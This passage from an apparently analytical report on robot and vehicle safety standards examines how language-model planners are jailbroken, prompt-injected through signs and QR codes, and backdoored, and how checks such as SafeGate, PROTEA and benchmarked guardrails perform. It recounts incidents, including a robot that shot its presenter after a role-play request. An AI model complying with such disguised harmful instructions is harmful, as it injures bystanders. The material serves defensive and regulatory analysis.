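| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
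| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged message has a risk value of 4. The maker has to decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. For example, the maker might authenticate messages to the headlamps or stop the gateway from forwarding lamp commands from the navigation computer.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for estimating feasibility, so the result depends heavily on the method the maker uses. Marques and colleagues propose one that draws on a public catalogue of attack patterns, and it gives the same headlamp attack a risk value of 3. They suggest that this lower value may be more realistic, but their evidence is weak because they compared two scenarios and both methods gave the same result for one of them.

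Breier and Hou show that the disagreement can be much larger. They examine three methods that the standard gives as examples. The simplest is based only on where the attacker has to be, and rates any attack that requires physical access as having very low feasibility. Another uses a formula from a scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and gives every physical attack the same result. The third adds up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

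A driver who puts a weight on the steering wheel needs less than a day, no expertise, no inside knowledge and no special equipment, and has unlimited access to the car. Each factor scores zero, so feasibility is high, and if the possible crash is severe, the risk value is 5. The method based only on the attacker's position gives very low feasibility, because the weight requires physical access, and a risk value of 2. That low rating makes little sense for a trick any driver can perform, and a maker who used this method would have little reason to prevent it.

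A maker might also leave the driver out of the analysis. Breier and Hou observe that owners are easily overlooked as attackers, because the standard rates harm to road users and an owner seems unlikely to attack their own car. They argue that owners are in scope when the damage affects other people, and mention defeated speed limiters and disabled safety monitors. Their argument would cover a driver who fools the monitor and then hits a cyclist.

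It is still debatable whether hanging a weight on the wheel is an attack on a security vulnerability. The sensor measures the force correctly, and no message is false. But a security engineer could argue that the weight compromises the integrity of the information, because the system takes the signal to mean that a hand is on the wheel. If the maker's security team rejects this argument and its safety team applies the exclusion in ISO 21448, neither analysis will include the trick.

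### The legal duty to assess threats

In countries that apply it, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new vehicle type. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes it uses to find and treat risks. The certificate is valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's parts, the interactions between them and any external systems. ISO/SAE 21434 gives engineers a way to do this work.

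The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. A low rating can therefore reduce outside scrutiny as well as the manufacturer's own effort. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored threats on the regulation's list, has not taken proportionate measures, or has not sufficiently tested whether those measures work. Breier and Hou note that the list includes stolen cryptographic keys, test connections left over from development, and manipulated hardware. Manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that are not on the list.

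UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. This definition is wider than the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious third parties in that it does not require an outsider, a break-in or even bad intent. But UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", without explaining what makes a threat a cyber threat. An authority could read the term as including words spoken to a car's computer, or as requiring interference with the computer itself.

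After the sale, manufacturers still have to monitor vehicles for new attacks and vulnerabilities, including vehicle types no longer in production, and respond within a reasonable time to those that need a response. This duty could cover a published jailbreak, as under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What the rules on automated driving add

At Levels 3 and 4, the car performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, and at Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. ISO/TS 5083, ISO's technical specification for these systems, brings the separate analyses closer together. Its late draft, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), is based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for a given function in a given environment. The draft adds connections to cybersecurity that were not in the 2020 report it replaces, but according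 to its scope, it only outlines "cybersecurity considerations".

A note in the draft extends the safety case to foreseeable "intentional and unintentional" ways of switching the system on and off. This would include a passenger deliberately pressing the wrong button, but ISO limits the note to switching on and off and does not mention harmful instructions given while the system is running.

ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It helps a maker analyse errors and weak performance in a model. Those two standards leave attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, so a maker still needs it to assess a deliberate attack on the model.

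The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities will approve vehicle types. The United Nations notified the parties on 30 July that Regulation No. 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026), so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

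These rules require an automated system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. That approach should suit language models, because no fixed list of test sentences could represent everything a passenger might say. The result also depends on whether the manufacturer considers deliberate instructions when it writes its safety case.

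The UN rules address security partly through reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, in line with Regulation No. 155 where it applies. This would widen reporting, because nobody would have to show that an attacker had compromised the unit. The proposal would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the automated system's "control channel". That change is less helpful for cars that take spoken instructions, since the deleted entry could most naturally have covered them.

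Lawmakers elsewhere have also placed the subjects side by side. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approval of fully automated vehicles, has sections on operational safety and cybersecurity in the same annex. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China plans mandatory national standards that add user training and information to help prevent "misuse and abuse". Training may help drivers who misunderstand a system, but it is unlikely to deter those who misuse it deliberately.

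In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI in vehicles, with processes for data, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers would not need a new approval each time they update a model. They could then respond quickly to a new jailbreak, but authorities would have to trust them to check that the update had not made ordinary driving less safe.

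### When passengers give instructions

Suppose a driverless taxi has a planner that takes spoken instructions. A passenger tells it that the street is a film set, that the people on the pavement are stunt performers, and that it should drive along the pavement for the next shot. The planner treats the story as true.

Under ISO 21448, the classification of a passenger's made-up story depends heavily on the passenger's motive. If a child invents it as a game, the maker could treat the act as direct misuse and the planner's acceptance of it as a functional insufficiency. If an adult does the same for a dare, the act looks more like feature abuse. If the passenger wants to injure somebody, the definition of misuse excludes the act. The planner has the same weakness in each case, so a maker that looks for it with innocent passengers in mind may also find the weakness a malicious passenger would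 exploit.

The draft of ISO/TS 5083 defines a passenger as somebody with no role in operating the vehicle, which makes it hard to classify someone inside who talks the taxi onto the pavement. ISO treats planning a manoeuvre, but not choosing a destination, as part of the driving task, and this person is influencing a manoeuvre. Calling them a driver would also be odd, since the taxi's designers never meant anyone inside to drive it.

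If the maker treats the story as an attack, its risk under the ISO/SAE 21434 points system can change quickly. An expert who spends three months finding a wording that works would score 17 points for time and 6 for expertise. With nothing added for the other factors, the total is 23, which means low feasibility and, for a severe injury, a risk value of 3. Once the wording is public, any passenger can read it aloud. The total then falls to zero and the risk value rises to 5, although the taxi's software has not changed. Breier and Hou describe the same jump for hardware attacks after somebody publishes the method.

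UN Regulation No. 171 offers a more practical model, even though it covers only cars with a supervising driver. A driver may command a lane change, but the system may start it only when it is safe, and never when it detects a risk of collision in its path. The system also may not let the driver set a default speed above the limit. These rules apply whatever the driver's reasons. A taxi with similar checks outside its planner would not drive onto the pavement once it detected people there, even if the planner treated them as stunt performers. The checks would not stop it from carrying out an order to follow someone home from a bar, because it could do so at a safe distance and within the speed limit.

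## What a jailbreak changes inside a robot

The planner is the language model that turns instructions into actions. A check outside it could keep a driverless taxi off the pavement whatever its passengers said. Where a similar check belongs in the home robot depends on the steps between a spoken instruction and the movement of the robot's arm.

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a robot powered by a foundation model as a loop. The user's task, the robot's memory and its sensor readings feed a description of the scene. From this the robot derives its reasoning, a plan, executable actions and finally a movement, which changes the scene and starts the loop again. The researchers classify an attack by the first point in the loop that the attacker makes untrustworthy, and treat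 later failures as consequences. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to get past a model's refusals. It enters at the start of the loop, through the channel in which users are entitled to set the task.

### From words to movement

When the visitor tells the home robot the story about the play, speech-recognition software first transcribes it. The jailbreak doesn't affect this step, and the transcript is accurate, as it would be if the visitor had typed the story into an app.

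The planner reads the transcript, a description of the room and its maker's standing instructions. The jailbreak changes the planner's output but not its program or its weights, the numbers set by training. The planner would refuse if the visitor asked it outright to scald somebody. In response to the story, however, it writes a plan to fetch the kettle, carry it to the sofa and tip it, and this plan is the first thing inside the robot that is wrong.

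The robot then checks the plan against a list of permitted skills, such as going to a place, grasping, lifting and pouring. The jailbreak doesn't need to add a skill to the list, because the plan uses only permitted ones. The harm comes from the parameters each skill takes, such as what to pour and where. Liu and colleagues call this interface the privilege boundary, because it is where a model's output gains the power to move something. The plan would pass if the list named only skills, but restricting the parameters too, for instance by allowing the robot to pour only into a container, would stop it.

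The jailbreak has not changed the motion controller or the safety controller. The motion controller plans a path for the arm and sends commands to the motors. It steers round the coffee table and keeps the kettle level until it pours, as it would when serving tea. The safety controller does not intervene, because speed and contact force stay within their limits.

According to Liu and colleagues, a jailbreak leads to harmful physical action only if the model accepts the harmful aim, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot can carry the plan out. Many jailbreaks that work on text fail in a robot because the arm cannot reach the object, the robot lacks a skill or a collision rule stops the movement. Counting every missing refusal as a successful attack therefore overestimates the physical danger. This should not reassure makers much, however, because a robot that cannot reach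 an object cannot use it for ordinary tasks either, and buyers will want robots that can.

In some robots, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and words directly into motor commands, without a separate planner. Of the 58 attack records, 25 concern models of this type. These models may never output a plan that another program could read, in which case only the motor commands can be checked.

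### Three other kinds of interference

Prompt injection, a backdoor and a network takeover could all end with the same man under the same kettle. They differ in what they alter on the way:

| Interference | What it alters first | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The planner's response to somebody who may give it orders | All software, settings and sensor readings |
| Prompt injection | Which words the planner treats as an order | All software and settings |
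| Backdoor in the model | The planner's weights, before the robot reaches its owner | Other software, and the planner's behaviour until a trigger appears |
| Network takeover | Any software the intruder can reach | Possibly nothing |

In a prompt injection, the robot's camera may read a note on the fridge correctly, but the planner wrongly treats the note as an order. A filter for harmful wording does not solve this, because a harmless sentence can do damage if the robot obeys it. For example, such a filter would not catch a note on the medicine cabinet that says "use the blue bottle". Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each piece of information with its source and limiting what each source may influence. The robot could then use a note to identify what a bottle contains, but not as an instruction to give anyone a dose. This would do little against a jailbreak, because its source is a person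 who is allowed to speak to the robot.

A backdoor is a hidden response that somebody trains into a model. A planner with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word, object or situation appears, and then produces the plan the attacker wanted. The person who triggers it may be innocent. *MuTRAP* (2025) demonstrates a backdoor with several triggers in robot task planners, including on a real robot. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because attackers design it to leave normal performance unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe one type built to survive later retraining. A digital signature confirms that the robot runs the model its maker released, but this may not help, because the maker may have built that model on one that already had the backdoor.

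Security standards address network takeovers more directly than other kinds of interference. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026 *UniBLEed*, a write-up of an attack on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot without pairing or a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists the G1's EDU version with firmware up to 1.5.2 as affected.

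*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an intruder's control extends to the computer that runs the robot's walking. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme, who writes that an intruder could replace the onboard AI models, tamper with perception and movement, and "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a machine weighing about 40 kg. One compromised G1 could also attack others nearby, although Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room. Unitree fixed a weakness in its cloud service that the attack had relied on, but when The Hacker News reported the flaws, nobody had verified a firmware release that fixed the rest.

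A jailbreak leaves a home robot's force limit in place, but an intruder may be able to remove the limit if it is in software they can rewrite, as it was in the MiR-100 transport robot. But a jailbreak needs only a sentence that anybody can repeat, while the G1 attack took an expert about three months of research and requires someone nearby with a radio.

In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk from December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported using prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree robots to run their own code with full administrative rights. A maker therefore can't assume that a jailbreak leaves the software intact unless the planner has no access to the underlying system. The maker can block that access by giving the planner a short list of physical skills and no way to write files or run programs.

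### Harms that speed and force limits do not stop

In 2024 researchers jailbroke several robots controlled by language models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists blocking emergency exits and deliberately colliding with people among the results. Newer work finds that robots remain vulnerable. In a real-world test reported in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), 18 of 20 harmful instructions got past the security checks, and the robot carried out 12.

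Limits on speed and force work well against collisions. If somebody persuades a home robot to punch a person, the arm approaches slowly, touches the person and stops pressing. The same limits reduce the danger of crushed fingers and of a robot driving into a child, whether the cause is a jailbreak, a bug or a vague instruction, because they depend only on how the robot moves.

Speed limits, force limits and protective stops do much less when the danger lies in what the robot carries, where it stands or what it leaves behind. Handing somebody the wrong medicine takes the same movement as handing over the right one. A robot can bring a knife to one of two people in a fight at the same speed as it would bring it to a cook, though the result could be fatal. If it holds the knife point first, the force limit also loses much of its value, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can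 break the skin through a blade. A robot that blocks the only exit during a fire does harm by standing still, so a protective stop would keep it in the way.

The second group includes many of the ways people are hurt at home. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites National Safety Council figures of nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A robot that moves gently is less likely to knock someone over, but moving gently does not reduce the risk of poisoning.

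To prevent these harms, some part of the robot has to recognise what an object is, who will receive it and what is likely to happen next. Jindal and colleagues tested how well language models do this, using scenarios based on American hospital records. Three leading models from September 2025 identified the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. The best model correctly judged how a proposed action would affect the danger in only 74% of cases. Two of the three were also much worse at recognising risks in video than in text, by 27 and 40 percentage points. Newer models have probably improved, but these weaknesses matter for a robot because it has to judge actions from what its cameras show. The tests also didn't include any attempts to mislead the models.

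### A safety gate based on ISO 12100

Several research groups have put a separate check between the instruction and the robot's movement. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which takes its definitions from ISO 12100 and its hazard categories partly from ISO 13482. For example, a full kettle is a hazard, and a person close enough for it to harm is in a hazardous situation. SafeGate counts a command as safe if the robot would not pass through any foreseeable hazardous situation while carrying it out.

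The system has six stages:

1. A language model looks for hazards in the command itself, then in the surroundings, then in what the robot knows about the user. At each level it considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, as well as dangers that the finished task would leave behind.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template in a library that people have written. A template states the conditions that would prevent the harm.
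3. A fixed set of rules authorises the command, rejects it or defers it. It rejects severe hazards that nothing can prevent. It defers if important information is missing or no template fits.
4. For an authorised command, the system combines the templates into a contract, with conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that call for an immediate halt.
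5. Software simulates the plan step by step and compares every state with the contract.
6. A monitor enforces the contract while the robot moves. Once it has halted the robot, the planner cannot restart the task.

For example, if the owner told the robot to take hot tea to "my granddaughter", SafeGate should detect that the girl's age is missing and prompt the owner for it. Existing systems that check only for broken rules tend to miss such gaps, because the command breaks none.

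Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks. SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, given the same information and asked to decide directly, also authorised none of the unsafe tasks, but only 51.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe tasks. SafeGate blocked every task in 30 simulated household scenes, but all 30 were hazardous, so a robot that refused everything would have done equally well. The results on a physical robot are only qualitative.

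The benchmark result is impressive for ordinary mistakes and careless orders. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because Obi and colleagues report no attempts to deceive the system. Persuasion cannot change the fixed rules in the third stage, but those rules act on a list of hazards that a language model writes after reading the command. If the visitor's story leads that model to leave the sleeping man off the list, the rules have nothing to reject. Zero failures in 100 tasks is also consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3%, and an attacker would look for the cases that fail.

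### Checking the plan without the story

PROTEA, a plan checker by Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), uses a second language model to judge the planner's output. In the published algorithm, this model receives the next action, the actions already approved, the skills available and the current state of the relevant objects, but not what the user said. It would therefore judge the action of tipping a full kettle over an occupied sofa without receiving the visitor's story about a play.

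Altaweel and colleagues built PROTEA to detect harmful plans in which no single step looks harmful. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, put the cup on a table, do several other chores and then serve coffee in it. PROTEA leaves out objects that the plan never uses and updates a record of the rest after each step, so the record given to the judge shows that the cup still contains bleach.

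To test PROTEA, researchers took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them, drawing on 91 examples they had written by hand. The examples included putting metal in a microwave and a cat on a hot stove. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Using six language models as judges, the researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method that gives the judge the whole plan at once.

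With the simpler method, Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and Phi-4 only 50.7%. PROTEA helped the weaker judges considerably, particularly when the harm was spread through a long plan. For the stronger judges, it mostly added false alarms. Grok-3-mini still caught about 95% of the harmful plans, but the share of its alarms that were justified fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. When they looked at one step at a time, the stronger judges flagged a robot for merely walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels.

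The loss of important belongings was the hardest kind of harm to detect, because clearing a box into a bin looks like tidying up unless the judge keeps track of what is inside. Altaweel and colleagues had a real robot arm carry out one such plan, throwing away a medicine container while serving coffee. The demonstration showed that a robot can execute such a plan, but it did not show that PROTEA reliably stops one.

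A judge that doesn't receive the speaker's words is a better defence against persuasion than one that does, but it still needs an accurate account of the scene. If the robot's vision system misidentifies the man as a heap of blankets, the judge will approve the pour. Liu and colleagues also warn that a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model or rely on the same record of the scene.

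### How the checks perform under attack

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) was the first systematic comparison of such checks under jailbreaks. It tested six of them, one at a time, on the same simulated household robot, using 300 unsafe instructions, disguised with five known attack techniques, and 300 safe ones. SafeGate and PROTEA were not among the six.

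Without a check, the robot caused the intended harm in 47.74% of the attacks. The planner in the main test was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure may be different for newer planners. These are the results for four of the checks, on instructions and plans in text form:

| Check | When it acts | Attacks ending in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
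| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | Before each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (trained classifier) | After planning | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (trained classifier) | After planning | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe (rules written by a language model) | Before each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe gives by far the best protection, but it refused nine out of ten reasonable requests, and hardly anyone would keep a robot that did that. It also had access to the simulator's record of where everything was, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to work out where things are from its sensors.

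Llama Guard offered the best compromise when it checked the instruction before planning began. It blocked only 2.7% of safe instructions and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 20.1%. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the overall ranking stayed the same, with this Llama Guard setup first and RoboSafe last.

The two trained classifiers stopped fewer attacks when they were given an image of the scene as well as the text. After planning, for example, the share of attacks that Llama Guard missed rose from 44.4% to 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text. This is troubling because the man on the sofa is visible only in the picture. A maker cannot assume that a text classifier will notice a person under the kettle once it is given a camera feed.

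A check on the instruction can block a harmful task before the robot moves, but a check on each action may intervene only after the robot has carried out part of the plan, when it could already be standing in the living room with boiling water. The maker then also has to decide how the robot should stop safely, because freezing with the kettle half tilted would be dangerous. RoboSafe's checks added about 23 seconds to an average task, while the trained classifiers took less than a second and AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time.

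These percentages describe how well a check performed against a particular set of attacks, and people will invent others. Unlike the performance levels of ISO 13849-1, they are not based on failure rates. They are useful for choosing between designs, and they also suggest that designs should be combined. A quick check on the instruction could catch crude attempts, a judge that never reads the instruction could examine the plan, and a narrow fixed rule could cover the few actions with the worst consequences, such as pouring hot liquids. No test has yet shown how well that combination would work.

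### When warnings stop the robot needlessly

An attacker can use a robot's caution to disrupt it. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short, false spoken warnings, of the kind a bystander might call out in an emergency, to the audio transcript of a simulated home robot. The model did not have to break any rule, because stopping is the right response to a genuine warning.

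In tests of four models, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in an average of 67.6% of trials when there was no special defence. Warnings about things a camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. Claims about faults inside the machine worked better, since the model had no temperature reading or other measurement to check them against.

Steinberg and Gal then tried seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. Telling the model to treat all audio as unreliable reduced needless stops to 11.7% on average, but often replaced them with another kind of disruption. One model, Qwen3-VL, stopped in only 10% of trials but failed to get on with its task in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning. Roughly two-thirds of that figure came from a tendency to do this even without an attack. More seriously, all four models responded to fewer than 7%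 of genuine hazards under the same instruction, so a robot would probably ignore an owner who shouted that a child was in the way.

The tests covered the model's decisions, not a physical robot, but the problems in use are easy to foresee. A hidden loudspeaker could stop work in a warehouse, and staff learn to ignore real alerts after false ones. At home, a robot might stop while bringing its owner urgent medicine. Frequent needless stops would also tempt people to defeat the safeguard, as an awkward interlock does.

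The channel through which a robot receives information seems to matter more than the wording of its instructions. When the operator's orders came through a separate text channel, false warnings in the audio succeeded in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when both came as audio. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying who is speaking before the words reach the language model, and using hardware interlocks or a dedicated safety classifier, but did not test these measures.

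For the home robot, this favours handling "stop" outside the planner. A simple speech recogniser could pause the arm whenever anyone shouted, and the robot could then check its temperature sensors and the space around it before carrying on. A prankster could still interrupt the tea-making, but could not get the robot to ignore a real warning. Someone who shouted because the kettle was tilting over the sofa could pause the arm without going through the language model.

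## Is a jailbreak misuse, attack or defect?

A jailbreak looks much the same inside the home robot whether the speaker is joking, in a hurry or trying to hurt somebody. But the rules often depend on who is speaking and why, so the maker has to classify jailbreaks before it knows which rules apply. Foreseeable misuse belongs in the safety engineers' risk assessment, while an attack usually goes to security specialists. If a jailbreak shows that the robot is defective, the maker may have to redesign it or compensate injured people, however its engineers classified the jailbreak.

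### Seven cases with one robot

In each of these cases, the home robot does something that could injure a person:

| Who acts, and what happens | Channel | Aim | Anything altered? | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner hands the robot a BB gun for a video and asks it to play a villain | Speech | Entertainment | No | The owner and anyone nearby |
| An eight-year-old, on a dare, gets it to drop a saucepan on a friend's foot | Speech | Showing off | No | The friend |
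| A carer says that a pan of boiling water is cold, so that the robot will carry it past a wheelchair | Speech | Saving time | No | The person in the wheelchair |
| A visitor uses the story about a play to make it empty the kettle over the sleeping man | Speech | Injury | No | The man on the sofa |
| Somebody puts up a printed sign telling robots to leave their load on the top stair | Camera | Unknown | Only the surroundings | Anyone who uses the stairs |
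| An intruder breaks in over the internet and raises the force limit | Network | Injury or ransom | Yes, the safety software | Anyone within reach |
| A supplier's employee trains a hidden response into the planner before delivery, and a guest happens to say the trigger word | Supply chain, then speech | Sabotage by the employee, none by the guest | Yes, the planner's weights | Anyone within reach |

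The child and the carer are the easiest to classify. ISO 12100 lists the behaviour of children and taking the line of least resistance, so the maker has to plan for both as foreseeable misuse. The carer's lie is also like a worker taping a spare magnet to a door switch, because both give the machine false information to get a job done sooner.

The owner's video is foreseeable misuse on almost any reading. The owner doesn't want to injure anyone, and asking a robot to act out a scene is normally lawful. Security standards offer little protection here, because the owner is an authorised user. A robot maker who followed the approach of ISO 21448, the vehicle standard, might exclude the video as feature abuse, even though the machinery standards include it.

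The intruder is just as clearly a security matter. IEC 62443 addresses such break-ins, and so do the Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption and malicious attempts. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes UniPwn, a Bluetooth weakness in four Unitree models that gave an attacker complete control. An infected robot could infect others nearby without anyone's help.

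DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model, a hidden response that a single code word could trigger. The Machinery Regulation's duty to protect critical software against intentional corruption fits this case, but the robot's maker may have received the model already corrupted and had no way to notice. Product liability is clearer, because it doesn't depend on whether the maker was at fault. The preamble to the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), states that a manufacturer can be liable for defective free software that it builds into a product, even if the software's non-commercial developer is not. A robot maker who started from a free model could therefore be liable for a backdoor in it.

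UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research in which text on signs, posters or other objects took over an autonomous system's decisions. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 showed a Unitree Go2 robot dog a QR code containing instructions to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read the code. Speech near its microphone could also make it more aggressive. BT6 did not break into the controller, steal a password or alter the firmware for these demonstrations.

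The Machinery Regulation probably covers the sign on the stairs, whatever its writer intended. It requires control systems to withstand both intended and unintended external influences, so the maker would have to deal with both a trap and a notice written as a joke. This is easier to argue for a sign than for an owner's spoken order, because the robot has no general duty to obey signs and is nearly as useful if it ignores them.

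The visitor is the only one of the seven that no rule clearly covers. The Machinery Regulation's clause on malicious attempts comes closest, but it applies only from 20 January 2027, and only if the home robot counts as machinery and the visitor as a third party. The current ISO 12100 covers the visitor only if foreseeable misuse includes acts with a harmful purpose. Under IEC 62443, an assessor could find that every required measure had worked. If the owner gave the same order with the same aim, even the Machinery Regulation's clause would probably not apply. If the visitor went on to take over the robot's software, as Qu and colleagues did with Unitree robots, the rules on break-ins would apply.

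### A robot that shot its presenter

The case of the owner's video resembles an incident from December 2025. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* describes a video by the channel InsideAI, in which ChatGPT controlled a humanoid robot, apparently a Unitree G1, holding a BB gun. The presenter, Jason Howell, invited the robot to shoot him, and it declined. He then threatened to turn off AI forever unless it fired. It replied that its safety features prevented it from harming him, and agreed that there was no way round them. When he asked it to role-play a robot that would like to shoot him, it agreed at once and shot him in the chest.

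*AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* (Lam, 2025) also reports that the robot refused several times before Howell changed tactics. The refusals would have looked reassuring in a short test, but the request that eventually worked needed no technical knowledge.

The video is weak evidence of how often such a request would work. InsideAI made it as entertainment, and a human helped send the commands, although PC Gamer says the person did not interfere with the AI's instructions. A computer and robotics company supplied the robots, so Howell may not have owned the one that shot him. But the video is good evidence of what people will do with a robot, because Howell had an obvious reason to try and published the result for others to copy.

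It is less clear that the G1's manufacturer should have planned for this, because the robot served only as a body for ChatGPT. Under the preamble to the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's software being added just because it made the connection technically possible. The home robot's maker could not use this defence, because it chose the planner and sells it as part of the robot.

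Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports similar results from his team's experiments. The robots easily rejected orders such as "hit that person", but complied when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

### What makes a deliberate act foreseeable

Guide 51 requires makers to consider readily predictable behaviour but gives no threshold for deciding when a deliberate act is predictable. Foreseeability also matters in American courts. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, states that a manufacturer's duty of care includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), product liability law generally limits a manufacturer's responsibility when misuse was not reasonably foreseeable.

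Published demonstrations are the most obvious evidence. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) went in draft to NVIDIA, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree, the makers of the robots tested, before its release. Those companies have known about the problem since 2024, and other robot makers could have read about it soon afterwards. But a laboratory demonstration shows only that an act is possible, since researchers try many things that customers never would.

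A published jailbreak could spread from a demonstration to common use, as a method of stealing cars did in the United States. In 2021 and 2022, a TikTok trend showed people how easily they could steal certain Hyundai and Kia cars, and a wave of thefts followed (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave*, 2025). Before the videos, a carmaker could have argued that few thieves knew the method, but that argument became much weaker once millions of people could watch it demonstrated.

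An act is also more predictable when it is easy, because more people can do it. *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the robot's language model and can only speak to the robot, as any ordinary user would. Almost everyone in a household can do that. Ease alone doesn't make an act predictable, though, since hardly anyone throws a kettle even though anyone can.

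The maker therefore has to consider motive as well. Curiosity, boredom and impatience are common enough to need little proof. Malice is rarer but documented. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes tests in which researchers drew harmful tasks partly from FBI reports on technology-based abuse, such as stalking with AirTags and spy cameras. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. A home robot's maker could study records of domestic abuse as it studies burns and falls, because people who already use a partner's phone against them may well try to use the robot too.

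Past incidents are the best evidence of foreseeable misuse, and a robot may record them itself. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer should count as knowing about a potential harm that its AI's logs or its own risk assessments identified. If the maker could read a home robot's record of refused requests, it would learn how often people ask the robot to hurt someone, and which wordings they try next. A maker could be tempted to avoid this knowledge by keeping no records. But Guide 51 calls for designers to look for evidence of how people behave, so misuse should not count as unforeseeable just because the maker declined to look. The maker would also need to protect people's privacy, since the record would contain conversations from their homes.

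The answer also depends on how precisely the maker has to foresee the act. Many people could have predicted that someone would try a story, even though nobody could have predicted the visitor's exact one about the rehearsal. Designers of interlocks plan for workers to use handy objects without having to predict which ones. By that standard, role-play is a foreseeable way to jailbreak a robot, even when the script is new.

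### The case for misuse

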